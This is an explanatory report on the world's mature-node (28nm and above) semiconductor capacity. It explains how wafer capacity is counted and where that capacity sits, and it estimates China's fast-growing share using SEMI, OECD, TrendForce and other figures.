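# Global mature-node chip capacity, China's expansion of it, and the AI compute it could yield

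## What is a mature node, and how is chipmaking capacity counted?

Mature nodes are the older generations of chip manufacturing technology, usually those labelled 28 nanometres (nm) or more. Their chips control car engines and washing machines, regulate the voltage in phone chargers and drive the pixels of a television. Mature nodes make up about 60% of the world's chipmaking capacity, according to *Section 301 and China* (2025), a briefing by the US Congressional Research Service. China is adding more of this capacity than any other country, and US export controls, which restrict logic chips at 16/14nm and below, do not affect most of this expansion.

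The same plants could in principle make artificial intelligence processors, either at 28nm or after an upgrade to finer nodes. The computing power they could yield depends first on how many wafers they can process. Estimates of it also depend on how the publishers of wafer counts define "mature", "capacity" and "Chinese", because their definitions differ.

### Wafers, layers and nodes

A wafer is a thin round slice of very pure silicon. A fab, short for fabrication plant, builds hundreds or thousands of identical chips on each wafer at once, and a packaging plant later cuts them apart. The fab builds the chips in layers. The transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, are in the bottom layer, at the surface of the silicon, and layers of metal wiring above connect them. For each layer, machines deposit a film, project a pattern onto it with light (lithography) and etch away the parts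 the design does not need. A wafer goes through this cycle dozens of times before it leaves the fab.

A node is one generation of this process, meaning a set of design rules and manufacturing techniques, and is named with a number in nanometres. A smaller number means denser transistors. Through the 1970s and 1980s, the number matched the length of the transistor's gate, the electrode that switches it on and off. According to IEEE Spectrum's *A Better Way to Measure Progress in Semiconductors*, this changed in the mid-1990s, when chipmakers began to shrink gates faster than everything else, so that transistors at the "130nm" node had 70nm gates. Later nodes were still given smaller numbers, but nothing in a 7nm chip is that small, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Experts Invent a New Way to Track Semiconductor Technology*, and neither the gate length nor the wire spacing of a 28nm chip is 28nm.

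### Why the line falls at 28nm

The 28 nm boundary marks two changes, one in the shape of the transistor and one in its cost, even though the number in the node's name doesn't measure anything.

Up to the 28nm generation, transistors were planar, or flat, with a gate on top of a channel in the silicon surface to control the current. As the channel gets shorter, the gate controls the current less well, and some leaks through even when the transistor is off. The FinFET reduces this leakage by raising the channel into a thin fin and wrapping the gate around three sides of it. *The chip landscape*, a study of world chipmaking by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), places the change from planar to FinFET below 22nm and notes that it made design and production more complex and expensive. The 28nm generation was the last planar one to be very widely used, although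 planar processes also exist at 22nm and 20nm.

The cost argument goes back to Zvi Or-Bach, the head of a small chip technology company, who wrote in 2014 that the cost of a transistor had stopped falling at 28nm. Until then, each new node had cut it by roughly 30%. Or-Bach later cited a 2023 industry conference talk by Google's Milind Shah, who also found that the cost had stayed flat from one generation to the next. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* dates the change to 2012, when the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had its 28nm planar process in mass production, and reads Shah's chart as showing a flat or even rising cost for 100 million transistors since then.

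The claim calls for some caution because chipmakers keep their wafer costs secret. Cadence, a maker of chip design software, reported a conference speech in which Greg Yeric of ARM Research traced all the early graphs of rising costs to a single consultancy report, which was itself based on a model. Shah's chart at least came from a company that designs its own chips. Nobody disputes that companies behave in a way that fits the claim. Finer nodes are still worth the money for phones and data centres, where speed and energy use matter most, but the maker of a door-lock controller gains little by moving to one. *Thin Ice*, a study of Chinese legacy chips by the New York research firm Rhodium Group, reports that the industry calls 28nm the "forever node" because it is very cheap and good enough for many cars and factory machines.

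Classifying nodes by the lithography equipment they need gives a different dividing line. According to the OECD, nodes at 40nm and smaller depend on immersion lithography, which projects deep-ultraviolet light through a film of water, and nodes at 5nm and smaller need much scarcer machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. A 28nm fab therefore needs immersion lithography, as a 7nm fab does, while a 90nm fab does not.

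### Four meanings of "mature"

The boundary has a legal form in the United States. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 pays companies to build fabs there, and its "guardrails" bar those companies from materially expanding their chipmaking in foreign countries of concern for ten years, as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Final National Security Guardrails* explains. In China, the limit bites below 28nm. That makes the meaning of "legacy", the law's word for mature, worth money, and the regulation, in the eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor*, the government's online text of federal rules, spells it out:

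- A logic chip, digital or analog, is legacy if it is of the 28nm generation or older, which the text glosses as a gate length of 28nm or more for a planar transistor.
- DRAM, the working memory of computers, is legacy above a half-pitch of 18nm (half the distance between repeating features). NAND flash, the storage memory, is legacy below 128 layers. Chips that use certain emerging memory technologies do not qualify.
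- No chip with FinFETs or any later transistor design is legacy, whatever its number. Neither is a chip with advanced three-dimensional packaging, nor one that the government deems critical to national security.

The ban on FinFETs is the most important part of the definition because node names are marketing terms, and a company could otherwise call a process whatever the rule allowed. The Commerce Department must revisit the definition periodically, starting in August 2024, according to SEMI's *US Department of Commerce Issues Final Rule on Implementation of CHIPS Act*. Chinese industrial policy, by contrast, treats 28nm as an advanced technology and so encourages investment in it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

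Market researchers use their own bands. TrendForce is a Taiwanese firm whose figures appear in most debates about Chinese capacity. Its *China’s Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (2023) labels the mature group ">28nm" and the advanced group "<16nm". Read literally, the mature label excludes 28nm itself. TrendForce's *Mature Process Capacity to Grow 6% in 2025; Chinese Foundries Lead Expansion* (2024) uses "28 nm and above", which is surely what the firm meant in 2023 too. SEMI (2025), the chip industry's global trade association, uses different bands, calling 7nm and below "advanced", 8nm to 45nm "mainstream" and only 50nm and above "mature".

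| Source | Where 28nm falls | What "mature" or "legacy" covers |
|---|---|---|
| eCFR | Legacy | Planar logic of the 28nm generation or older, plus older memory |
| Congressional Research Service | Mature | 22nm or 28nm and larger |
| TrendForce | Mature | 28nm and above |
| OECD | Mature logic | Logic chips at 20nm and above |
| SEMI | Mainstream | 50nm and above |

SEMI's "mature" figure leaves out all of the 28nm and 40nm lines, where China is doing much of its building, so it understates the world's 28nm-and-above capacity. Adding SEMI's "mainstream" band overstates it, because that band also contains 14nm FinFET logic and a great deal of memory. By the OECD's count, most of the world's capacity between 6nm and 22nm makes memory chips. *Legacy Chip Overcapacity in China*, a 2024 essay by Paul Triolo for the Washington think tank CSIS, excludes memory from "mature", as most writers on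 the subject do. The safest reading of an unexplained "mature" is 28nm and above, without memory.

### What the fabs make

Mature-node chips are cheap, so although they made up 88% of all chips sold in 2023, they accounted for only 40% of the value, the Congressional Research Service reports. Cars in a US government survey of 97 companies contained over 1,700 chips on average, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*.

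Each type of product is made at the range of nodes that suits it. Microcontrollers, the small self-contained computers inside appliances and cars, use nodes from 28nm to 65nm and larger. Radio chips commonly use 45nm to 90nm. Analog chips, which handle continuous signals such as sound or temperature, and power management chips, which supply the right voltage to the rest of a circuit, mostly use 90nm to 180nm. Discrete power parts, which are single large switches for motors and chargers, use nodes up to 350nm and gain little from shrinking because they must carry heavy current.

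Display drivers, which set the brightness of each pixel, need a high-voltage manufacturing process. TrendForce found several foundries racing to offer one at 40nm and 28nm. An image sensor often stacks two chips. The chip that captures light is made at 65/55nm or coarser, and the chip that processes the image is made at about 45/40nm.

Two fabs at the same node may have little in common. In the OECD's example, a company that wants a second supplier for a 40nm power management chip cannot use a 40nm line set up for radio chips. Many fabs run several of these specialised processes side by side. Of the 244 fabs in the OECD's data that can make mature logic, only about a quarter make nothing else. When the OECD totals capacity by type of chip, it counts a mixed fab's full capacity under every type the fab can make, so a plant with capacity for 40,000 wafers a month that offers both analog and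 specialty memory adds 40,000 to each total. Adding these totals together therefore greatly overstates the world's capacity.

### Wafers per month

Capacity is measured in wafers per month (wpm), also written as wafer starts per month. The OECD defines it as the maximum number of wafers that a fab can process in a month. This count does not reflect the chips' size, function or yield (the share that work), so a wafer of simple power switches counts the same as a wafer of 28nm microcontrollers.

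Wafers come in several diameters, chiefly 150mm, 200mm and 300mm (6, 8 and 12 inches). To add up capacity across sizes, analysts convert each size to 200mm-equivalents by area. Area grows with the square of the diameter, so one 300mm wafer counts as (300 ÷ 200)² = 2.25 wafers, and a 150mm wafer counts as a little over half. A fab that can process 40,000 wafers of 300mm a month therefore has a capacity of 40,000 × 2.25 = 90,000 wpm in 200mm-equivalents. Press reports often omit the unit, and a reader who mistakes 200mm-equivalents for 300mm wafers will overstate capacity by a factor of 2.25.

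A count in 200mm-equivalents also differs from a count of 200mm fabs. SEMI's *Global 200mm Fabs to Reach Record High Capacity by 2026* covers only the 336 fabs and lines that handle actual 200mm wafers, at nodes of roughly 80nm to 350nm, so it includes no 28nm lines.

Capacity is the most a fab can process, and fabs usually process less. Utilisation is the amount processed divided by capacity. Rhodium Group gives the industry's ideal as around 80%, and CSIS puts the normal range at 70–90%. CSIS says full use is undesirable because machines break down and need maintenance, and the few fabs that ran at 99% during the pandemic shortage were overworking their tools. Some spare capacity is therefore deliberate, as a cushion against fires, earthquakes and sudden orders.

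In the market for 200mm wafers, output could rise in 2026 even as capacity falls. TrendForce's *Rising AI-Driven Demand for Power ICs and Capacity Cuts* (2026) projected a 2.4% fall in the world's 200mm capacity for the year, as TSMC and Samsung wound down old lines. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, an analysis for the research firm IDC, put the fall at about 3%. Demand for power chips, much of it from AI servers, was lifting average utilisation at the ten largest foundries from around 80% to nearly 90%, according to TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs* (2026). If the 2.4% cut applied evenly to those ten companies, they would process about 10% more wafers than the year before with less equipment. At 90% utilisation they would also have little spare capacity, so a new product would have to displace an existing one.

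### Whose capacity is it?

A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs. An integrated device manufacturer (IDM), such as Texas Instruments or Infineon, designs its own chips and makes them in its own fabs. Samsung and Intel do both. The difference matters to anyone who wants to redirect a fab, because a foundry line is open to any customer who has a design and can pay, while an IDM uses its line for its own chips.

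Most of the world's mature capacity belongs to integrated device manufacturers (IDMs), according to CSIS, but foundries held about 60% of the mature capacity in China in 2023. Surveys that cover only foundries, as many of TrendForce's do, therefore tend to show China with a larger share than surveys of all fabs do.

The OECD assigns each fab to the economy where it stands, but fabs can also be counted by where their owner is headquartered. That can be hard to determine. STMicroelectronics is incorporated in the Netherlands, has its legal seat in Switzerland and runs fabs in Singapore, France and Italy, and most commercial datasets list it as Swiss or Italian. The choice of method makes a large difference for China. When the Bureau of Industry and Security asked US companies which of their products contained Chinese chips, products worth 66% of sales contained or probably contained at least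 one chip from a Chinese-owned foundry. The figure rose to 84% when it included chips from fabs that foreign companies such as TSMC and Samsung run in China.

To see how these choices compound, suppose a Taiwanese foundry owns a fab in eastern China that can process 40,000 300mm wafers a month. A quarter of that capacity is at 28nm, the rest is at 65nm and 90nm, and the fab is running at 80% utilization.

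Two compilers can correctly report different capacities for the same Taiwanese-owned plant in China. One counts capacity by location, converts it to 200mm-equivalents and assigns all of it to the finest node the fab can make, so its table lists the plant as 90,000 wpm of Chinese capacity at 28nm. The other counts by ownership, leaves wafers at their real size and splits capacity by node, so its table adds nothing to China and 10,000 wpm at 28nm to Taiwan. The plant actually produces 8,000 wafers a month at 28nm, or 18,000 in 200mm-equivalents, a fifth of what the first table implies.

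### Who does the counting

The closest thing to a census of the world's fabs is SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026), a spreadsheet that the industry association updates every quarter. No government publishes one. The edition for the third quarter of 2026 lists 1,612 facilities and production lines, including 150 expected to start volume production in 2026 or later. For each line, SEMI's analysts gather what they can from company filings, investor presentations, spending plans and industry contacts, and fill the gaps with what SEMI calls "best-educated estimates". They then add up the lines to get totals for each country and the world. A single-user subscription costs $11,100 for a company outside the association. Non-subscribers see only the press releases, which give totals and growth rates but seldom figures for individual lines.

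Knometa, TechInsights and the OECD also compile fab data. Knometa covers more than 400 fabs and checks its bottom-up count against demand-side estimates. It also has a "mature" class, the third of four, after "leading edge" and "lagging edge". TechInsights sells a database of 300mm fabs. The OECD's database covers 1,433 fabs but draws largely on data from SEMI and TechInsights, supplemented by desk research, so a match between OECD and SEMI figures is only weak confirmation of either. The OECD's agreements with SEMI and TechInsights limit how much detail it can publish. It gives no error margins because it regards its inputs as informed guesses, not observations.

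The OECD's comparison of sources on Samsung's foundry business shows how rough the guesses are. Samsung's website advertised eleven nodes, including 70nm, 90nm, 130nm and 180nm. SEMI listed five, none coarser than 28nm. TechInsights listed eight, including a 65nm process absent from Samsung's own list. SEMI records one node per fab, often the finest, while TechInsights gives a range with rough shares. The OECD warns that its data therefore tend to overstate capacity at the smallest node in each fab. If a fab makes some 28nm chips and many coarser ones, for example, the data will tend to overstate its 28nm capacity.

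The OECD, however, thinks its own figures probably understate China's real capacity. Chinese chipmakers have little reason to publish what they have built, because foreign governments are worried about Chinese overcapacity. Some commercial datasets added new Chinese fabs only after journalists had reported on them.

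## How much of the world's wafer capacity is at 28nm and above, and where is it?

Around 60% of the world's wafer capacity is at 28nm and above. That is roughly 20 million wafers a month in 200mm-equivalents, and about a third of it is in China. These figures are estimates, because the US chip industry's trade body has published a count that stops at 2023, and SEMI's public forecasts for 2025 use different bands. Subtraction using SEMI's figures alone gives a range of 42% to 69% of all capacity, which OECD data narrow to around 60%.

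### SEMI's three bands

In January 2025, SEMI (2025) forecast that global fab capacity would reach 33.6 million 200mm-equivalent wafers per month (wpm) that year, with 2.2 million at 7nm and below, just over 15 million at 8nm to 45nm, and 14 million at 50nm and above. SEMI also gave totals of 4.5 million wpm for DRAM, 3.7 million for 3D NAND (flash memory with its cells stacked in layers) and 12.6 million for foundries. These totals overlap with the node figures, so a DRAM line is counted both under DRAM and under its node.

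The three bands add up to 31.2 million, 2.4 million short of the total. Rounding explains some of the gap, because "over 15 million" could be 15.4 million. The rest may be lines that make power switches or sensors, for which a node label means little. That is a guess, but the OECD had similar trouble classifying fabs in its database, where 375 have no chip type.

SEMI has since updated some of these numbers. In its fab forecast for the third quarter of 2026, it expects total capacity to grow by 5% in 2026 and 6% in 2027. If the 2025 figure still holds, total capacity in 2026 would be 35.3 million wpm. For 7nm and below, SEMI (2025) gave 982,000 300mm wafers a month in 2025 (2.2 million in 200mm-equivalents, the same as before) and 1.16 million in 2026 (2.6 million). For memory, SEMI (2026) projected 4.1 million 300mm wafers a month in 2026 (9.2 million in 200mm-equivalents). SEMI has not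 updated the two older bands in the same way, so the calculation has to start from 2025.

### Narrowing the range

The 50nm-and-above band, all of it mature, makes up 14 ÷ 33.6 = 42% of world capacity. The total share at 28nm and above must be higher, because this band leaves out every 28nm, 32nm, 40nm and 45nm line.

For the ceiling, take the total and remove the 7nm-and-below band and the memory: 33.6 − 2.2 − 4.5 − 3.7 = 23.2 million wpm, or 69%. This sum rests on a few assumptions:

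- The memory figures are in 200mm-equivalents, like the total. They almost certainly are. If they were 300mm wafers, DRAM and NAND would fill more than half of the world's capacity.
- No memory line sits in the 7nm-and-below band, where the sum would remove it twice.
- All DRAM and 3D NAND falls outside "mature".

The 69% is too high because it still includes logic capacity between 8nm and 28nm, mainly FinFET processes at 16/14nm and 12nm. The OECD lists 48 fabs that can make logic below 20nm, with an average capacity of 72,000 wpm, or about 3.5 million in total. Nearly all of these fabs make nothing else, so there is little double counting. Subtracting SEMI's 2.2 million at 7nm and below leaves about 1.3 million between 8nm and 20nm. Removing that lowers the ceiling to 21.9 million wpm, or 65%.

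The lower bound can also be raised. Most DRAM and NAND production uses nodes between 6nm and 22nm, according to the OECD, so nearly all of the 8.2 million wpm of memory should be inside SEMI's 8nm-to-45nm band. Subtracting that memory and the 1.3 million wpm of logic finer than 28nm from the band's 15 million leaves 5.5 million. Adding the 14 million at 50nm and above gives 19.5 million, or 58% of world capacity.

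| What the count includes | Million wpm, 2025 | Share of world capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 50nm and above only | 14.0 | 42% |
| Everything except DRAM, 3D NAND and 7nm and below | 23.2 | 69% |
| The same, minus logic from 8nm to 20nm | 21.9 | 65% |
| The same, minus the 2.4 million in no band | 19.5 | 58% |

The 58% and 65% figures differ only because SEMI's bands leave out production lines with a capacity of 2.4 million wpm. If those lines do make power switches and sensors, 65% is closer to the true share.

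The same calculation for 2026 gives 56% to 63%. Part of the drop is real, because capacity at 7nm and below is growing much faster than the rest. Part of it probably comes from counting memory more broadly in 2026. In SEMI's 2025 forecast, DRAM grew by about 7% and 3D NAND by 5%, yet memory as a whole grew by only 2.9%, so other memory lines must be shrinking. The 2025 calculation leaves those lines in the mature total.

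The 5.5 million wpm between 20nm and 45nm, equal to about 2.4 million 300mm wafers a month, matters most for AI processors because it includes all the 28nm lines. It is also the least certain figure here, because it is the remainder after several subtractions. An error of one million wpm in the memory count would change it by almost a fifth. SEMI also records only one node per fab, which adds errors in both directions. A fab that runs both 14nm and 28nm is probably left out of the mature total altogether, while one that runs 28nm and 65nm may be counted entirely as 28nm.

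Lines that process actual 200mm wafers will have a capacity of 7.9 million wpm in 2026, according to SEMI's *200mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026). That is more than a third of the world's mature capacity, and none of it can make 28nm chips.

### Do other estimates agree?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body for US chipmakers, also arrives at roughly 60% in its *SIA Response to USTR Section 301 Trade Investigation* (2025). Its data come from SEMI too, so the match helps confirm the arithmetic more than the underlying data. But the association had access to the line-by-line figures and did not need to work backwards from the bands.

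The association reports that mature capacity grew from 6 million to 8.5 million wafers a month between 2015 and 2023, but it doesn't state the wafer size. These must be 300mm wafers. Going by the growth rates that SEMI (2024) published, world capacity in 2023 was a little under 30 million 200mm-equivalent wafers a month. 8.5 million 300mm wafers equal 19.1 million 200mm-equivalents, or 64% of that total. If they were 200mm wafers, the share would be less than 30%, half of what the association itself gives. The Congressional Research Service reports the same 41.6% growth in world mature capacity, but for 2020 to 2023, while the association's figure covers the eight years from 2015.

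In 2023, TrendForce put the ratio of mature to advanced foundry capacity at about 7 to 3 and expected it to hold until 2027. The mature share looks higher than in SEMI's world total because that total includes memory, while foundries make hardly any DRAM or NAND. Without memory, mature nodes account for 77% to 86% of SEMI's total. This is higher than the foundry share because integrated device manufacturers make so many of the world's power and analog chips.

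The 7-to-3 ratio implies that about 8.8 million of SEMI's 12.6 million wpm of foundry capacity is mature. Another 11 to 13 million mature wpm would then belong to integrated device manufacturers, which fits CSIS's view that they own most of the world's mature capacity.

### Where the capacity is

The Semiconductor Industry Association breaks mature capacity down by region, but only up to 2023, and it groups Taiwan and South Korea under "other". For 2023, it puts China at 3.0 million wafers a month, or about 6.8 million in 200mm-equivalents. SEMI's public regional totals for 2025 cover all nodes together. Its June 2024 forecast put China first with 10.1 million wafers a month, 30% of the world's capacity, followed by Taiwan with 5.8 million and South Korea with 5.4 million. These totals are a poor guide to mature capacity. Almost 80% of South Korea's capacity is between 6nm and 22nm, according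 to the OECD, because Samsung and SK Hynix mostly make memory there.

The table below repeats the calculation for each region, subtracting the OECD's figures for memory and for logic below 20nm from SEMI's totals. Where the OECD gives only one of the two figures, the remainder is a maximum.

| Region | All nodes, 2025 (million wpm) | Remainder, mostly mature (million wpm) | Main owners of mature lines |
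|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10.1 | 7.3 | SMIC, Hua Hong, Nexchip, CR Micro |
| Taiwan | 5.8 | About 3 | TSMC, UMC, PSMC, Vanguard |
| Europe and the Middle East | 2.7 | Up to 2.7 | Infineon, STMicroelectronics, NXP, Bosch |
| Japan | 4.7 | Up to 2.5 | Sony, Toshiba, Renesas |
| Americas | 3.2 | Up to 2.4 | Texas Instruments, GlobalFoundries, Onsemi |
| Southeast Asia | 1.8 | Up to 1.8 | STMicroelectronics, GlobalFoundries |
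| South Korea | 5.4 | Up to 0.8 | Samsung, DB HiTek |

The remainders add up to 20.5 million wpm, which is within the range of 19.5 to 21.9 million calculated from the node bands. China's 7.3 million is 36% of that total.

This method combines two databases that differ slightly. The OECD puts Japan's capacity at more than 5 million wpm, while SEMI put it at 4.7 million. The gap is wider for China. Pranay Kotasthane's summary of the OECD study, which is also the source for Taiwan's memory capacity here, gives China's total as 12 to 13 million, estimated from a chart. That total would put China's mature capacity at 9 to 10 million wpm. The difference is partly because the OECD includes research and pilot lines. Its data are also more than a year newer than SEMI's forecast, and China was building fabs throughout that period.

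China has the most capacity in each of the main mature product groups. The OECD finds that fabs able to make power chips and other discrete parts have a capacity of 6.28 million wpm in China, 2.42 million in Taiwan and 1.60 million in Japan. For analog chips, China has 3.64 million, Taiwan 2.09 million and the United States 1.90 million. These groups overlap, and the OECD calls the shares rough indicators.

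Mature logic, which the OECD defines as 20nm and above, is the group closest to AI processors. The world has 244 such fabs with an average capacity of 47,000 wpm, or about 11.5 million wpm in total. China has around 37% of that capacity (4.23 million wpm), Taiwan 22% (2.48 million) and Japan 11% (1.24 million).

China and Taiwan are the only economies where foundries, which make chips for other firms, hold more than half of the capacity, by the OECD's count of the 50 largest chipmakers. Across all nodes, Taiwan had about 46% of the world's foundry capacity in 2023 and China 26%, according to TrendForce's *China and US Bolster Semiconductor Independence*. South Korea had 12%, the United States 6% and Japan 2%. Singapore and Malaysia have around 6% between them, mostly in foreign-owned plants, Tom's Hardware reports. Japan, Europe and the United States have plenty of mature lines, but most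 of those lines make only their owners' chips. A firm without a fab that wants mature wafers from outside China therefore depends heavily on Taiwan.

China is also the only large chipmaking economy where the top five companies hold less than half of the capacity. SMIC, the biggest Chinese foundry, had a capacity of 355,000 wpm at its three 200mm sites by the third quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Global 8-Inch Wafer Market Tightens* (2026), which cites the Chinese trade site ijiwei. CR Micro, an integrated device manufacturer, had about 210,000 and the foundry group Hua Hong 190,000. Together, the three hold only about a tenth of the world's 200mm capacity.

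### Why estimates of China's share differ

Published estimates of China's share run from 17% for 2015 to 42% for 2028, and people often compare them even though they measure different things. Lily Feng, the president of SEMI China, gave the highest estimate at a trade fair in Shanghai, where she said China would have 42% of capacity between 22nm and 40nm by 2028, according to a Reuters story in Inside Retail Asia (2026). *China's 28nm foundry capacity to hit 31% by 2027*, an article by Liang in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, gives a lower forecast for almost the same chips.

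| Source | What it covers | Year | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group | Legacy chip production | 2015 | 17% |
| | | 2023 | 31% |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | Capacity at 28nm and above, all fabs | 2015 | 19% |
| | | 2023 | 33% |
| TrendForce, October 2023 | Mature foundry capacity | 2023 | 29% |
| | | 2027 (forecast) | 33% |
| TrendForce, December 2023 | Mature foundry capacity | 2027 (forecast) | 39% |
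| TrendForce, cited by the Congressional Research Service | Mature-node chips produced | 2024 | 34% |
| IC Insights, cited by the Congressional Research Service | 28nm to 65nm | 2020 | 18% |
| | | 2023 | 31.5% |
| CSIS | Chinese firms, 28nm to 65nm | 2024 | About 27% |
| | Chinese firms, 90nm to 180nm | 2024 | About 20% |
| SEMI China, in Inside Retail Asia | 22nm to 40nm | 2026 | 37% |
| | | 2028 (forecast) | 42% |
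| Liang | 28nm foundry capacity | 2027 (forecast) | 31% |
| Tom's Hardware | Foundry capacity at all nodes | 2030 (forecast) | 30% |

Estimates of China's share differ partly because of how they treat foreign-owned fabs. CSIS counts Chinese companies, wherever their fabs are, and puts their share at about 27% for 28nm to 65nm. IC Insights, a market research firm, gives 31.5% for the same nodes at about the same time. Counting by location would produce a gap like this because it includes the fabs that TSMC and other foreign companies run in China. The count by location is arguably better for estimating what Beijing could redirect in a crisis, though a foreign-owned fab might not run for long without its parent company.

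China's share also depends on which nodes are counted. It is higher at the finer mature nodes, where China has built most recently, than at 90nm to 180nm, where American, European and Japanese companies have run power and analog lines for decades. So SEMI China's 37% for 22nm to 40nm is compatible with a lower share of mature capacity overall. Liang's 31% is harder to reconcile with SEMI China's figure. The most likely reason for the difference is that Liang's figure covers only foundries and only 28nm, where TSMC and its Taiwanese rival UMC are both large.

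TrendForce raised its forecast of China's 2027 share from 33% to 39% within two months, but its figures for Taiwan suggest that the increase does not reflect faster expansion in China. In October 2023, TrendForce put Taiwan's share of the world's mature capacity at 49%. In December, it put Taiwan's share at 68% of advanced capacity but only 46% of the total. All three figures are for 2023, and they cannot all be right under one definition, because a country's share of the total must lie between its shares of mature and advanced capacity. TrendForce must therefore have changed its method or its data between the two forecasts.

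One possible explanation is a switch from counting capacity by owner to counting it by location, which would move Taiwanese-owned fabs in China from Taiwan's total to China's. Working back from the December figures gives China about 34% of mature foundry capacity in 2023 if mature and advanced capacity were split 7 to 3, or 31% if they were split 8 to 2. Both are above the 29% that TrendForce published in October, so at least some of the jump from 33% to 39% comes from a change in how capacity was counted.

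A switch of this kind would also explain why TrendForce's 29% for China's share in 2023 is lower than the Semiconductor Industry Association's 33%, even though surveys of foundries tend to show China with a larger share than surveys of all fabs. Counting by owner would lower TrendForce's figure, as would missing some of China's many small producers.

Some of the remaining differences come from loose wording. Rhodium Group and the Congressional Research Service both use "production" for figures that others give as capacity. Tom's Hardware puts China's mature-node market share at 28%, which could mean its share of production or of capacity. The Congressional Research Service projects from IDC data that China could make over 38% of mature chips by 2030, "if not sooner".

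Good evidence supports a share of about a third in 2023 for all fabs in China, whoever owns them. The subtraction above puts that share at 33% to 38% in 2025. If the OECD is right that commercial databases miss Chinese fabs, the real share is higher.

### TSMC and Samsung close old lines

While China adds mature-node capacity, the two largest foundries outside it are closing some of their oldest lines. TSMC began to wind down 200mm production in 2025. According to Taiwan's Liberty Times, it has told customers that Fab 2 (150mm wafers) and Fab 5 (200mm) will close by the end of 2027, and has offered to help them move their products, in some cases to 300mm lines. Samsung planned to shut its S7 fab at Giheung, South Korea, in the second half of 2026. The Korean trade paper The Elec reports that this would cut Samsung's 200mm capacity from about 250,000 wpm to under 200,000. Image sensors and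 display drivers, two of those lines' main products, have been moving to 300mm wafers, and the old fabs no longer cover their costs.

These cuts are small by world standards. Samsung's is less than 1% of all 200mm capacity. Still, TrendForce estimated that world 200mm capacity fell 0.3% in 2025 and projected a steeper fall for 2026, because the additions planned by SMIC and Taiwan's Vanguard were too small to offset the closures.

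SEMI, by contrast, expects total 200mm capacity to grow by 3% in 2026 and by another 2% in each of the following two years, with 16 new high-volume fabs starting up from 2026. The two forecasts probably conflict less than they seem to, because TrendForce's estimate comes from a survey of foundries, whereas SEMI also counts integrated device manufacturers. Foundry capacity, which chip designers without their own fabs rely on, can shrink while companies that make their own power chips add lines.

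The closures so far do not affect 28nm, which needs 300mm wafers. TSMC also plans to cut mature capacity on 300mm lines, which might affect 28nm. TrendForce expects those cuts to happen gradually over one to three years. TSMC has a reason to go slowly, because its customers for advanced chips also need mature ones, such as the controllers that monitor servers and the photonic chips that carry data as light. Customers also need time to retire old products or approve a new supplier, and a new design takes nearly a year to go from tape-out to mass production. TrendForce therefore expects the full effect only after the second half of 2027.

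Some of the displaced orders will stay outside China. UMC has already received more of them, and a new Vanguard venture that licenses some of TSMC's processes has yet to start production. Others are going to Chinese foundries such as Nexchip, whose 300mm lines were already short of capacity in 2026. These customers left Taiwanese foundries that have been switching lines at 90nm and above from display drivers and image sensors to power chips, which earn more.

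But China cannot easily take on the 200mm work. Nearly half of the tools in its domestic 200mm fabs are more than ten years old, ijiwei reports. The fabs buy many of their lithography and etching machines second-hand, and a new tool takes more than 18 months to arrive.

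## How fast is China adding mature-node capacity, and who is building it?

China's mature-node capacity grew by about 13% a year between 2015 and 2023, and company results for 2026 show that the expansion has continued. Its total chipmaking capacity has been growing by about 15% a year, compared with 5% or less in most other regions. The best-known builders are the foundries SMIC, Hua Hong, Nexchip and CanSemi. The two largest of these account for only about a fifth of the capacity China adds in a year, because many other firms are building too.

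### The growth series

In June 2024, SEMI put China's capacity at 8.85 million wpm for that year, up 15%, which implies about 7.7 million for 2023. It forecast a further 14% rise in 2025, to 10.1 million. The forecast addition for 2025 was 1.25 million wpm, or 57% of the world's growth that year. These figures cover all nodes and owners. One of the main builders SEMI lists is CXMT, which makes DRAM, so some of the growth is not mature-node capacity.

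No public series follows the mature part year by year, but a rough one is possible:

| Year | All nodes (million wpm) | 28nm and above (million wpm) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | 2.6 |
| 2023 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| 2024 | 8.85 | – |
| 2025 | 10.1 | 7.3 to 8.9 |

The 2015 and 2023 figures for mature-node capacity come from the Semiconductor Industry Association and are converted to 200mm-wafer equivalents. Mature-node capacity outside China grew by less than 2% a year over that period.

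The range for 2025 is wide because its two ends come from different methods. The low end, 7.3 million, is SEMI's total minus memory and finer logic. It would mean that mature capacity grew only 7% in two years from the association's 6.8 million, which is hard to believe when China's total grew by 31%. The high end, 8.9 million, comes from assuming that mature capacity grew as fast as the total, and is probably a little high because memory makers were also expanding.

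Chip output has grown at a similar rate. China's larger industrial companies made 484 billion chips in 2025, up from 109 billion in 2015, according to *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade* (Wang, 2026). That is growth of 16% a year, but output is measured in number of chips, so a shift towards smaller ones would raise it without any new fabs.

TrendForce attributes nearly 70% of the current expansion in mature 300mm capacity to Chinese foundries. Rhodium Group's 2024 count of planned additions puts China's share at 55%, with 4 million wafers per month in China and 3.3 million elsewhere. TrendForce's figure is probably higher because it comes from a survey of foundries.

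The gap in growth rates may narrow. SEMI expects China to keep the largest installed capacity through 2027 and to buy more chipmaking equipment than any other market in 2026. But it expects equipment spending in 2026 to rise by 98% in the Americas and 191% in Europe and the Middle East, and those machines will add capacity over the following years. It is unclear how much of that capacity will be mature-node, because AI demand is driving much of the spending.

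### The main foundries

| Company | Sites | Finest mature process | Capacity (thousand wpm, 200mm-equivalent) | Next addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | Shanghai, Beijing, Shenzhen, Tianjin | 28nm | 1,117 | About 20 a quarter at the latest pace |
| Hua Hong | Shanghai, Wuxi | 40nm | 636 | Third phase at Wuxi |
| Nexchip | Hefei | 28nm, newly developed | About 305 (estimate) | 124 |
| CanSemi | Guangzhou | 55nm | 142 (end of 2025) | 128 |

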